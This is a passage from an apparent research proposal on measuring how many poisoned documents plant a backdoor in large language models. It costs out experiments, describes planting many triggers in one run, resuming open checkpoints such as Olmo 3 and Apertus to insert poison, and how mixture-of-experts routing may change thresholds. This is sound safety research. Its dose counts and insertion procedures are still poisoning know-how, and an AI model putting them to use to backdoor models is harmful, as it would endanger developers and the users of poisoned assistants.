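The original study trained nine models for each combination of model size and amount of training text, one for each pairing of three poison doses and three seeds. Nine Chinchilla-optimal models with 70 billion parameters would cost about $7.4 million. Training nine more on half as much text and nine on twice as much, as Souly and colleagues did at their two smallest sizes, would raise the total to $26 million. At 405 billion parameters, the nine models would cost about $250 million and the full set of 27 about $860 million.

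Much of this would add very little information. Researchers can omit the runs at 500 documents, and a single tenfold increase in clean text would test dilution better than the original fourfold range. Separate models for each dose may also be unnecessary if one model can carry several backdoors.

Seeds are harder to give up, because repeated runs are the only direct evidence of reliability. Suppose an attack works in a fraction p of training runs. The chance that it works in all of n runs is pⁿ. The lowest p that is still compatible with n successes out of n, at one-sided 95% confidence, is the one for which

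pⁿ = 0.05

| Successes out of the same number of runs | True success rate is probably above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 14 | 80% |
| 29 | 90% |

Each setting in the original study had at most three seeds, and three successes in three seeds are compatible with an attack that fails more often than it works. The study's 24 runs with 250 documents are stronger evidence when pooled. All 24 succeeded, which puts the true success rate above 88% if it was the same in all eight settings. But pooling assumes that model size makes no difference, which is what a larger run is supposed to test.

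At 70 billion parameters, 14 successful runs would cost $11 million. A single successful run would cost far less but provide almost no evidence about reliability. It could still refute a theory that predicts the attack will always fail, such as the theory that poisoning requires a fixed poison rate.

### Many backdoors in one model

The main way to reduce the cost is to plant many harmless backdoors in the same run, each with its own trigger and poison count. If the backdoors don't affect one another, a single model gives a whole dose-response curve.

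Privacy researchers have used a similar method for several years. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that no single training example changes a model's behaviour much. ε is the size of the permitted change, so smaller values mean stronger privacy. Auditors used to check the guarantee by training hundreds of models with and without a particular example, then testing how well someone could tell the two groups apart.

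Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replaced the hundreds of models with one. They flipped a coin for each of many test examples, called canaries, to decide whether to include it. After training, the auditor guesses from the model's behaviour which canaries went in. Setting aside a small extra term, the guarantee limits the chance of a correct guess to

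e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

If the auditor does much better than this over many canaries, the guarantee is false. Steinke and colleagues ran this test on an image classifier whose training guaranteed an ε of at most 4. With a single training run, they showed that the true ε was at least 1.8.

The privacy-auditing proof doesn't carry over to poisoning, since it applies to differentially private training, which deliberately limits the influence of each example. Interference also matters less in auditing. If canaries interfere with one another, the auditor guesses less accurately and gets a weaker but still valid lower bound on ε. In a poisoning experiment, interference could change the threshold itself and produce a wrong answer.

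In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten unrelated experiments during the pretraining of a single 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, and repeated them at three other sizes up to 2.7 billion parameters. The experiments changed 1.8% of the training data. One of them replicated two of Zhang and colleagues' backdoors, and the backdoor that leaks the prompt worked even in the smallest model, which has 179 million parameters.

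General performance barely changed. On 10,000 test questions unrelated to the experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for a model trained the same way without the experiments. But the poisoning experiment used 235 million tokens, about 560 times as many as in 250 documents of the original length. At that dose, a shift in the threshold could go unnoticed.

### When backdoors affect one another

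Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if the distribution of each experiment's results does not depend on which others share the run. They warn that experiments aimed at similar behaviours may not be independent. This warning applies to a set of backdoors that all produce gibberish, because their target behaviours are nearly identical.

The published evidence on interference between triggers is mixed. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), three triggers trained together had success rates within about two percentage points of the rates when each was trained alone. This is encouraging, but at doses well above the threshold, the rates could be this close even if training the triggers together had shifted the threshold.

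The clearest warning comes from OpenAI's *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned language models on ordinary tasks with a few invented records mixed in. Each record paired a made-up customer or email with a random four-digit code. After training, the team hid the code and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them. In some runs every record appeared equally often, while in others the number of appearances varied.

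With a 20-billion-parameter model, the median code from records that appeared four times ranked about 970th when every record in the run appeared four times, and first when other records appeared more often. The runs also differed in the total number of inserted records, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of mixing repetition counts.

In a more controlled comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images, the team kept the records of interest fixed and added other records that each appeared 8 or 16 times. With these additions, the median rank of a code seen only once rose from about 1,160th to about 160th out of 20,000.

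This was fine-tuning on memorised codes, so the size of the effect may be quite different for backdoors in pretraining. But if backdoors planted with many documents make those planted with few easier to learn, the low end of a dose-response curve will be too high and K\* will look smaller than it is. For example, a model that has learned to write gibberish after six different rare strings might need very few examples to learn a seventh.

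Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, found a related problem in one-run privacy audits of image classifiers. Similar canaries push the model in similar directions, so a model may seem to recognise a canary that it never saw. For linear regression, the simplest case, they show that one canary has no effect on another when the two are orthogonal under a suitable weighting. They therefore choose canaries that are as different from one another as possible.

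A poisoning experiment can only partly use that remedy, because different behaviours may have different thresholds. If the team gave every trigger its own behaviour, it couldn't tell whether a backdoor failed because the dose was low or because the behaviour was hard to learn. A reasonable compromise is to use several behaviours and plant each one at every dose. The team should also keep one trigger per behaviour out of the training data. If an unplanted trigger sets off the behaviour, the backdoors have generalised beyond the triggers they were planted with.

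### A test at small scale

Bordt and Pawelczyk offer a quick check for interference between experiments. They continue training a half-trained model for a few steps, with about 1% of the data coming from one experiment, and measure the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeat this for each experiment. The check detected a known connection between two science tests, where training on the answers to one raised accuracy on the other by 6.2 percentage points. It found no significant connections among their ten experiments.

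This would be a good way to discard pairs of backdoors that obviously overlap. It can't show whether a threshold has moved from 150 documents to 100, because it uses one high dose. To detect that shift, the team needs full runs with a single backdoor each, which are affordable at small sizes. A Chinchilla-optimal model with 600 million parameters costs about $60 to train at the assumed prices.

The comparison can be summed up in one ratio:

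R = K₅₀ with all the backdoors together / K₅₀ with one backdoor alone

K₅₀ is the count at which half of the attempts succeed. If R is close to 1, the backdoors are independent enough. An R of 0.7 would mean that the combined runs understate the threshold by 30%. They could still measure the trend with model size if R were 0.7 at every size, because a constant factor changes the curve's height but not its slope.

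It would be much worse if R changed with model size. If R fell from 0.9 at 600 million parameters to 0.5 at 7 billion, larger models would appear to need less poison in the combined runs, with an exponent a of about 0.24, even if model size had no effect. The team therefore has to measure R at several sizes. Wei and colleagues built a similar check into Hubble by training three extra 1-billion-parameter models, each with only one of their three groups of inserted texts.

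A passing result at 7 billion parameters would rule out a trend over the first factor of ten, but it wouldn't prove that the backdoors are independent at 70 billion. The unplanted triggers would still give some warning in the large model if the backdoors interacted there.

### One affordable design

The design below uses six behaviours. One is producing gibberish, and the other five are switching from English to one of five languages that are common in the training data. The team can test for all six as soon as pretraining ends. Each behaviour has eight triggers. One is never planted, and the other seven are planted in 60, 85, 120, 170, 240, 340 and 480 documents, respectively.

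A single power law fitted to the original results is consistent with a threshold of roughly 60 to 410 documents at 70 billion parameters, so these doses cover the range. A seventh behaviour, such as writing in capital letters, serves as a positive control with 3,000 documents. If even this backdoor fails, something is wrong with the training or the test.

The total is about 12,000 documents, or 20 million tokens at the original average length. These documents would make up 0.17% of the training data in the smallest run and 0.0014% in the largest, so any interference that depends on their share of the data should be strongest in the small models.

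| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Runs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 20 | 20 | $1,200 |
| 600 million | 120 billion | 200 | 20 | $12,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 20 | 10 | $6,700 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 20 | 4 | $33,000 |
| 7 billion | 1.4 trillion | 200 | 4 | $330,000 |
| 22 billion | 440 billion | 20 | 2 | $160,000 |
| 70 billion | 140 billion | 2 | 2 | $160,000 |
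| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 2 | $1.6 million |

The interference tests would come first and cost about $114,000. They would consist of 280 single-backdoor runs at 600 million parameters (two behaviours at seven doses, with 20 seeds each), 35 at 2 billion and nine at 7 billion. Training one unpoisoned model at each size would add $9,000. The whole programme would cost about $2.5 million, a third of the price of nine 70-billion-parameter runs, and would use seven times the compute of the original study.

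Models with 7 and 70 billion parameters are each trained on 140 billion and 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives the four combinations needed to separate a from b. On 1.4 trillion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model is heavily overtrained, but it takes a tenth of the compute of the 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same text. The 70-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens is too undertrained to be useful in practice, but it supplies the remaining combination with relatively little compute.

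The team draws a random position for every poisoned document, independently for each trigger, as in the original study. No training sequence contains more than one poisoned document, and no poisoned document appears twice. The team changes which dose each trigger gets from run to run, so that a trigger that is unusually easy to learn doesn't always affect the same point on the dose-response curve.

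The learning-rate schedule should have the same shape in every run, because the effect of a record's timing depends on the learning rate. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained their 20-billion-parameter model on some records eight times, in either the first or the last fifth of fine-tuning. The model remembered the late records far better when the learning rate was constant, but the early ones far better when it fell towards zero. Random placement averages over this effect only if the schedules match. All the runs in the square should also use the same batch size, and two of the four 7-billion-parameter runs on 140 billion tokens should use the larger model's learning rate.

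**Controls.** In addition to using unplanted triggers and unpoisoned models, the team tests every model on clean prompts and near-miss triggers. It can then post-train each model once and retest all the backdoors to get a second set of curves for the finished models.

If R changes clearly with size in the small tests, the team reduces the number of backdoors and tests again before starting the 70-billion-parameter runs. Otherwise, it fits a curve to the results of the smaller runs, registers a prediction and trains the first large model to the end. It doesn't stop early based on interim results, because the model might learn a backdoor late or forget one it learned earlier. The team restarts a run only if training itself fails, by criteria set beforehand.

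The second large run repeats the first, unless all the doses worked, in which case it uses lower ones, or all failed, in which case it uses higher ones. If two runs with the same doses give K₅₀ values that differ by more than a factor of 1.5, the team does a third run, which costs another $820,000.

**How much one run is worth.** A large model in this design has six backdoors at each dose, but these are not equivalent to six training runs. They share the same starting weights, the same order of clean text and any accidents along the way. If m backdoors share a run and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

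m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With six backdoors, that is six if ρ is zero, three if ρ is 0.2 and one if ρ is 1. The 20 small runs would give an estimate of ρ, although it might be different in a larger model. It matters a great deal here, because the largest agents that Hu and colleagues trained differed enormously between seeds. With one backdoor per model, nobody can tell whether the lucky run would have been lucky for every trigger.

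### What the results could mean

If the gibberish backdoor had a K₅₀ of 150 in the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens, measuring K₅₀ at the other three corners of the square would distinguish between several explanations consistent with the existing results.

| Explanation | 7 billion, 1.4 trillion tokens | 70 billion, 140 billion tokens | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
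| Neither size nor clean text matters | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Both matter and cancel out (a = b = 0.2) | 240 | 95 | 150 |
| Only clean text matters (b = 0.2) | 240 | 150 | 240 |
| Only model size matters (a = 0.2) | 150 | 95 | 95 |
| Models forget once the text exceeds about 260 billion tokens | 810 | 150 | 810 |

The first two explanations predict the same result for the most expensive run and differ only at the two cheaper corners.

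If the last explanation is right, none of the seven doses will work in either model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, but the backdoor with 3,000 documents should. The team would then know that K₅₀ is above 480 but not by how much, and the second large run would need higher doses. The team can detect the rise earlier in the 22-billion-parameter model, where K₅₀ should already have reached about 250.

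If gibberish still needs about 150 documents while the language switches need more as the training text grows, the fixed count is specific to gibberish. If the unplanted triggers start to work, the model has learned to respond to strange strings in general, and the counts for individual triggers no longer mean much.

### Adding test triggers to a developer's own run

At 405 billion parameters, a single Chinchilla-optimal run would cost about eleven times as much as this whole programme, so training such a model only to test poisoning makes little sense. But developers train models of that size anyway, and adding 20 million tokens to a 15-trillion-token run would raise its computing cost by about $70.

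Developers have already inserted test data into full pretraining runs. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that Google put canary text in PaLM 2's training data and tested how much of it the model could reproduce. Hernández-Cano and colleagues included a small amount of synthetic poison in Apertus's pretraining data for research, alongside book passages repeated between 1 and 128 times. Apertus is therefore a poisoned pretraining run well above 13 billion parameters, and the searches that found no such run missed it.

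The setup differs from the original experiment, however. The 70-billion-parameter model could encounter the poison only during its first 9 trillion training tokens, and then trained on 6 trillion more without it. The 8-billion-parameter version had poison in its first 7 trillion tokens, so the poisoning periods differ between the two sizes. The developers also left about 2% of tokens out of the training objective to discourage word-for-word memorisation, which could weaken some backdoors. Their technical report has a section on memorisation results but none on poisoning results.

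The poisoned data and many intermediate checkpoints are public, so anyone with enough hardware to run a 70-billion-parameter model could test whether the model learned the backdoors and when they faded. This would take a tiny fraction of the compute needed for a new training run and seems an obvious first step.

For a commercial developer, the most serious objection is that the released model would contain working backdoors. Even a backdoor that only makes the model produce gibberish could be a nuisance, because anybody who knows the trigger could put it on a web page that an assistant might read. Keeping the triggers secret reduces the risk but prevents others from checking the result. The developer could try to train the backdoors out before release, but would have to show that this had worked. A safer choice is to plant them in a large research model that the developer doesn't intend to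 release.

Developers may also worry that an experiment would damage an expensive model. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that this is why so few open training runs include experiments. Their results suggest that the damage is small, at least up to 2.7 billion parameters, and the proposed poison would be a far smaller share of the data than their experiments were.

The scientific objections are harder to meet. A commercial run has one seed, and its recipe can change midway. The Apertus team trained its 70-billion-parameter model on five successive data mixtures and its smaller model on four. A developer would have to train several small models with the same recipe and the same poison for comparison with the large one. It would also need to insert the poisoned documents after filtering and removing duplicates, and record which ones the model trained on.

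A company might publish a reassuring result and withhold an alarming one. Registering the experiment with an outside body before training would make this harder, since others would know that a result existed.

### Who has the computers

Public computing centres could run the 70-billion-parameter programme. Apertus's developers used about three and a half times as much compute, by the 6ND formula, to train their model on up to 4,096 GPUs of Alps, a Swiss public research system. With that many GPUs at the assumed speed, the full programme would take about 12 days of uninterrupted computing. One 405-billion-parameter run would take about four and a half months, which is a long time to occupy a machine that many research groups share.

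Britain has a similar national facility, Isambard-AI, which the University of Bristol operates with government funding. Souly and colleagues thank it for computing resources but don't specify which experiments ran there. They trained and tested the Pythia models on Baskerville, a University of Birmingham system. The collaboration also included Anthropic, so there is already a precedent for a joint public and private project on this subject.

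University groups working alone usually have to stop at much smaller models. Wei and colleagues chose 8 billion parameters as their largest size partly so that academics with limited computing could use the models. A university group could still run the interference tests at 600 million parameters, which need about 8,400 GPU-hours, or $17,000. Those tests should be finished and their results reviewed before anyone commits $1.6 million to the two largest runs.

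## Continued pretraining as a cheaper test

Almost all the compute in a full pretraining run goes on clean text. Continued pretraining avoids most of that compute by starting from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model that somebody else has already partly trained. The team adds poison to the next stretch of training data, returns to clean text and tests the resulting model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) suggested this as a first step towards measuring attacks on pretraining, when its authors knew of no such attack on a language model.

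Continued pretraining makes tests on open models of 32 to 70 billion parameters fairly affordable. It is much less certain that these tests give the right threshold count, because they leave out most of the clean training that a backdoor has to survive in a full run.

### How to resume a run

The model's weights alone are not enough. Most developers train with Adam or one of its variants, an optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters) that keeps two running averages for each parameter W. An update is

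W_new = W − lr × m / (√v + δ)

where lr is the learning rate, m is an average of recent gradients (which show how changing W would change the model's error), v is an average of their squares, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *LLMTailor* (2026) warns that without m and v, training can resume with large spikes or noisy updates. The poison would then arrive while the model was still unsettled.

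*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a format in which the weights and the two averages each take four bytes per parameter. A complete checkpoint in that format takes 384 gigabytes for a 32-billion-parameter model and 840 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model. Somebody who only wants to use the 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 gigabytes, so developers have a reason to publish only the weights.

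With a complete checkpoint, the test goes like this:

1. Load the weights, both averages, and the run's place in its learning-rate schedule and training data.
2. Train briefly on clean text and check that the loss continues the developer's own curve.
3. Replace a few clean sequences with poisoned ones at random positions over a fixed stretch, keeping the original batch size, sequence length and learning rate.
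4. Go back to clean text.
5. Test the backdoor throughout, and repeat the whole continuation without poison as a control.

The check in step 2 can be quite strict for some models. Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has a public checkpoint about every 4 billion tokens, according to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026). A team could train from one checkpoint to the next on the same data and compare its model with the developer's for about $250, at the prices assumed for the full runs. Apertus 8B's checkpoints are about 210 billion tokens apart, so the same comparison would cost about $14,000.

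Small changes to the recipe in step 3 can bias the count. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) inserted texts into Pythia checkpoints and, in one experiment, roughly doubled the learning rate to give the model a better chance of memorising a text in a single update. It also notes that shorter sequences make memorisation more likely when the number of sequences per batch stays the same. A higher learning rate and shorter sequences are reasonable choices for testing whether something can happen at all, but they would probably make a threshold look too low.

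A team should wait at least 50 updates after the last poisoned document before taking its first measurement. Chang and colleagues found that a model's recall of a new fact keeps improving for several updates after it trains on the text, because the optimizer's momentum term, m, carries part of each gradient forward. After 50 updates, less than 1% of that contribution is left.

### What the Pythia runs showed

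Souly and colleagues used the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model because its code, checkpoints and optimiser states are public. Its original training used 143,000 batches, each with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The team resumed training from the halfway point, batch 71,000, and planted the backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German.

The runs in which the model needed more poisoned samples at higher poison densities lasted 100 batches, with poison in every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch. At a given density, the attack's success depended mostly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, and the clean batches in between made little difference.

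A second set of 300-batch runs covered overall poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. The lowest rate is about one poisoned sample per batch, or roughly 300 in total, and the highest is about 15,000 in total. Attack success was again similar when models had seen the same number of poisoned samples. This is the most relevant evidence from Pythia because the lowest rate comes closest to how sparse poison is in real pretraining.

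The test of whether earlier clean training makes a model harder to poison used three checkpoints that had already trained on about 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens. At the same low learning rate, all three needed about four fully poisoned batches. They needed roughly as many when the test was repeated with the original learning rates, though the results were noisier at the earliest checkpoint.

Four batches contain about 4,100 samples, 16 times the 250 documents that worked in the full runs. The two numbers come from different behaviours and tests, so they needn't match exactly, but fully poisoned batches would probably also inflate the count, because the 4,100 samples take part in only four updates. The samples in a batch push the parameters in much the same direction, and Adam scales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a thousand similar samples don't move the model a thousand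 times as far as one. The proxy may therefore reproduce the finding that the number of poisoned samples needed doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, but not the figure of 250.

Even the independence is only partly established. All the clean text in the checkpoint test came before the poison, so the test cannot show whether clean text between poisoned documents erases what the model has learned from them.

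After five fully poisoned batches at the latest checkpoint, the team trained on clean text for the rest of the original schedule, a little under 1,000 batches. The success rate fell slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean batches. Immediately after the poisoning, the model also switched language on some similar but wrong triggers, but this soon mostly stopped. The poisoning did little general damage, as the model's scores on eight standard tests stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

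### Four ways the proxy can mislead

A lower learning rate sharply raised the number of poisoned examples needed when the same team fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo. Since learning rates usually fall during pretraining, a test that starts from a late checkpoint may overstate this number. In Llama fine-tuning, 100 or more poisoned examples at the end of training worked well with a constant learning rate, but poison at the end had little effect when the rate fell steadily towards zero.

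Chang and colleagues dealt with the problem by repeating their fact-learning test on three checkpoints at the same constant learning rate. A poisoning team should run its test at each checkpoint's original rate, to see what would happen to that model at that point in training, and again at a constant rate, to see whether the checkpoints differ for reasons other than the learning rate.

Poison may well have different effects early and late in training, since a small dose that worked at the start of Llama fine-tuning failed at the end, even with a constant learning rate. Souly and colleagues suspect that the clean examples had moved the weights to a point from which the backdoor was harder to learn. The size of the effect is uncertain because their paper isn't entirely consistent. In the caption of a related chart, they describe early poison as "mostly ineffective".

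Continued pretraining also biases the test in the other direction, towards overstating how well a backdoor persists, because a backdoor planted late has less time to fade. Late insertion similarly helped memorisation in the Hubble experiments.

Neighbouring checkpoints can differ for no obvious reason. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model consistently generalised better at 4.5 trillion tokens than at 4.9 trillion. Chang and colleagues saw much less stable learning in the earliest checkpoint of a 1-billion-parameter model than in later ones. One checkpoint is therefore too few, and three from well-separated points in training would be a sensible minimum.

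Limiting each batch to an average of one or two documents with the same trigger easily solves the density problem. The test then takes hundreds of batches instead of four, but it is still short compared with a full run.

Short continued-pretraining runs omit much of the clean text that a full run could include between and after the poisoned documents. If 250 poisoned documents were scattered over a run as long as Pythia's, about 570 clean batches would separate one from the next. The 300-batch runs with one poisoned sample per batch had almost no gap. They also had much less clean training after the poison than a full run could have. Suppose attack success fell from 90% to 80% between the 100th and the 1,000th clean batch. If the decay is logarithmic, success would be near 60% after 71,000 clean batches, about the number remaining at the halfway checkpoint.

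A short test may be most likely to mistake a temporary effect for a lasting one when the dose is weak, and a threshold count lies at the weak end of the dose range. In a full run on 210 billion tokens, Bordt and Pawelczyk mixed the answers to test questions into the training data. Repeating the answers four times raised the final model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and repeating them 144 times raised it by 19. They also found that the model had forgotten a substantial part of what it learned from the answers during the run.

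### Varying the gaps

A team can measure part of this error by spreading the same poison over increasingly long stretches. The design below uses stretches of 4, 16 and 64 billion tokens, each starting from the same checkpoint. For 250 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used in their full runs, the gaps and rates are as follows.

| Stretch containing the poison | Average gap between documents | Poison rate within the stretch |
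|---|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens | 16 million tokens | 0.011% |
| 16 billion tokens | 64 million tokens | 0.0026% |
| 64 billion tokens | 256 million tokens | 0.00066% |
| Full Chinchilla-optimal run, 70 billion parameters | 5.6 billion tokens | 0.00003% |

The team can reuse the 12,000 documents from the full-run design, with several triggers at each of seven doses, and estimate K₅₀ for every stretch of continued pretraining. These documents would make up 0.5% of the shortest stretch.

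If K₅₀ is the same in all three tests, gaps of up to 256 million tokens don't matter. If it rises from 100 to 150, the trend would put it at about 235 in the full run. Either way, the prediction is for a gap 22 times as long as the longest one tested, and none of the three tests would detect a backdoor that the model loses only after, say, a billion tokens.

Measuring the decay requires 16 billion clean tokens after the middle stretch. This brings the total to 100 billion, about 7% of the tokens in a Chinchilla-optimal run for a model with 70 billion parameters.

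### Open models large enough to test

At least three projects have published intermediate checkpoints of a dense model with well over 13 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model released with every intermediate checkpoint, the training data and the code. The second, Apertus, has 70 billion parameters. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 65-billion-parameter model whose developers published checkpoints with the exact sequence of training data for each.

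| Model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | GPU-hours for the test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 5.5 trillion | 170 | 18,000 | $36,000 |
| LLM360 K2 65B | about 1.4 trillion | 21 | 49,000 | $98,000 |
| Apertus 70B | 15 trillion | 214 | 53,000 | $106,000 |

The costs are for one series of 100 billion tokens from one checkpoint, at $2 per GPU-hour. The Olmo figure is based on its developers' report that pretraining took 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and 35 days on 1,024, including crashes. The Apertus figure uses the speed given in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), roughly 750 tokens per second per GPU for both the original model and its successor, reduced by 30% for interruptions. The K2 figure is the Apertus figure scaled by model size. K2's token count is also an estimate, based on its developers' statement that it took about 35% less compute than Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on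 2 trillion tokens.

These timings suggest that the prices given for the full runs were too low. They were based on 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, but the successor to Apertus trained at 195 to 325 trillion in its main stages. A full 70-billion-parameter run could cost from a quarter more than the estimate to twice the estimate.

It is unconfirmed whether the public files for these three models include optimiser states, and a team should check this before it budgets for anything else. Olmo 3 looks the most promising because the first OLMo models included them, which is why Chang and colleagues chose those models. If the states are missing, the team could approximately rebuild m and v by running a few hundred clean batches with the learning rate set to zero, then check that the loss continues its earlier trend once training resumes.

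I would start with Olmo 3 32B. It is the cheapest of the three, and Bordt and Pawelczyk have released software for inserting experiments into continued Olmo 3 runs. It could also help show how midtraining affects poison, which is a separate gap in the evidence. The developers followed pretraining with a midtraining phase of 100 billion tokens and published that data too. For about $36,000 more, a team could poison the last part of pretraining, run the original midtraining and measure how much of the poison's effect remained.

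K2 65B is the better comparison with the 72 models because it has nearly the same ratio of text to parameters as they do. Apertus is the largest, but its developers mixed synthetic poison into its first 9 trillion tokens. A new test on it would need different triggers and behaviours, plus a continuation without the new poison to show what the model already does. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter successor to K2 as similarly open, so it may be a fourth candidate.

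### Calibrating the proxy

All of this is only useful for predicting full runs if the short test has predicted some already. The comparison at each model size is

Q = K₅₀ from continued pretraining / K₅₀ from a full run

with the same triggers, documents and success criterion in both. Q doesn't have to be 1. If it were 0.6 at every size, the team could divide its 70-billion-parameter result by 0.6 and get a fair estimate. A Q that changes with size would do more harm, because the correction for a large model would itself be a guess.

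The full-run programme's 7-billion-parameter runs on 1.4 trillion tokens are well suited to this. They use as many tokens as a Chinchilla-optimal run with 70 billion parameters, so the same three stretches leave the same amount of clean text untested. A series on a 7-billion-parameter model would cost about $5,800. It also needs checkpoints from an unpoisoned model trained in the same way, which would cost about $82,000. If the full runs follow the recipe and learning-rate schedule of Olmo 3 7B, that model's public checkpoints can be used instead for free.

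The 600-million-parameter runs on 120 billion tokens allow a similar comparison. The team would shorten the two longer stretches in proportion and omit the shortest because it would contain too much poison.

The team should measure Q at 600 million parameters first, use it to predict K₅₀ for the full 7-billion-parameter runs, and register that prediction before those runs finish. A reasonable standard is for the prediction to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the measured value, which is one step between the planned doses. If it misses by more than that, the team shouldn't use the proxy to estimate thresholds for larger models. Even a prediction that meets the standard leaves a fair amount of room for error at larger sizes. If Q rose from 1 to 1.4 between 600 million and 7 billion parameters and kept rising at the same rate, it would reach 1.9 at 70 billion, and the predicted K₅₀ would be nearly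 double the true value.

### What a positive or negative result would show

If 250 documents planted the gibberish backdoor in Olmo 3 32B, even when spread over 64 billion tokens, the result would be evidence against the idea that size or long training makes a model resistant to poisoning. Olmo 3 32B is more than twice as large as any model in the original experiment and would already have been trained on trillions of clean tokens. If the team started near the end of pretraining and completed the original schedule, the run would also be a real example of poison that arrives late.

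A successful attack would not refute the theory of a fixed poison rate. Within the longest stretch, 250 documents make up 0.00066% of the tokens, about four times the rate that already worked in the 13-billion-parameter model. They are a far smaller share of all the text Olmo 3 32B has trained on, but most of that text came before the poison and could not dilute it.

A negative result needs more checking. If the positive control with 3,000 documents also fails, the resumption or the test is probably faulty. If the control works but 480 documents fail, the learning rate at that checkpoint may have been too low, so the team should repeat the test at an earlier checkpoint and at a higher learning rate.

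For some behaviours, experimenters also have to fine-tune the model before testing it. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in agents mostly emerged only after supervised fine-tuning, so a test at the end of pretraining could have missed them. Gibberish and language switching can be tested without fine-tuning. If they fail at several checkpoints of the large model after working in smaller models under the same procedure, that is good evidence that the large model needs more poison, and a strong reason to pay for a full run.

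The team can use calibration to decide which kind of result to trust more. If Q is consistently below 1, the short test is easier to pass than a full run, so a failure is strong evidence that the full run would fail too, while a success near the threshold means little. If Q is above 1, the short test is harder to pass. A backdoor that takes hold in it should also take hold in the full run, but a failure near the threshold means little.

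## Mixture-of-experts models

The pretraining experiments described so far all used dense models, which train all their parameters on every poisoned document. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, most parameters belong to experts that each process only some of the tokens, so the effect of 250 poisoned documents may depend on which experts process their tokens.

### How routing works

Each layer of a dense model contains a feed-forward network, which transforms every token's internal representation. An MoE layer has many smaller networks instead, the experts, plus a router. The router scores every expert for each token, and the token goes only to the k experts with the highest scores. For a token with representation h, the layer's output is

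y = Σ gᵢ(h) × Eᵢ(h), summed over the k chosen experts

where Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(h) is a weight based on its score. Each MoE layer has its own router and experts, so a token gets a new set of experts at each one. An expert that doesn't process a token learns nothing directly from it.

*GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University in China, describes an open model trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. The model has 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for each token. GLM-5 Team's model card for a newer version, *GLM-5.3*, still cites this report. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, GLM-5.2, from the same line, has 78 layers, and the last 75 are mixture-of-experts layers. Each of these has 256 routed experts, with eight active per token, and one shared expert that processes every token.

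If each expert consists of the usual three matrices, the dimensions on that page imply that the routed experts contain about 725 billion of the 744 billion parameters. Each token uses about 23 billion of those. The other 17 billion or so active parameters, in the attention layers, shared experts and elsewhere, process every token, as in a dense model.

### Which parameter count to use

*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) lists total versus active parameters as one of the two most important distinctions in measuring a model's size. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) includes both counts in its formula, along with data size, the number of active experts and the proportion of them that are shared. It argues that the standard formulas for dense models are insufficient for designing MoE models.

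The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter also doesn't transfer easily to MoE models. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) found that, for any given compute budget, the best MoE model uses less compute per token and trains on more text than the best dense model. GLM-5 was trained on about 710 tokens per active parameter but only 38 per total parameter, so whether it is heavily overtrained or fairly close to Chinchilla-optimal depends on which parameters are counted.

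These scaling laws estimate how well a model predicts text, and nobody has fitted one to backdoors in MoE models. In the K\*(N, D) formula, using GLM-5's total parameter count for N instead of its active count would divide the predicted threshold by 18.6^a. The threshold would fall by a factor of 1.8 if a is 0.2 and would not change if a is zero.

### Two opposite predictions for the threshold

With eight of 256 experts active per token and perfectly even routing, each expert in a layer processes one token in 32, or about 13,000 of the roughly 420,000 tokens in the original 250 documents. If the router instead always sends the poisoned tokens to the same eight experts, each of the eight processes all 420,000.

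Clean text is also divided among the experts. In a training set of 28.5 trillion tokens, each expert would process about 890 billion. With even routing, one in 68 million of each expert's tokens would be poisoned, the same rate as in the whole dataset. With concentrated routing, the rate for the eight chosen experts would be one in 2.1 million.

To turn this into a threshold, let s be the number of experts divided by the number active per token, here 32. Let c be the share of the poisoned tokens that reached, during training, the experts that will later process the trigger. Suppose that these experts need as much poison as a dense model with the same number of active parameters would need if it had trained on their share of the clean text. Then

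c × K\*(MoE) = K\*(dense) × s^(−b)

K\*(MoE) = K\*(dense) / (c × s^b)

where b is the exponent for dilution by clean text. The table assumes that the dense model needs 250 documents when trained on the full dataset.

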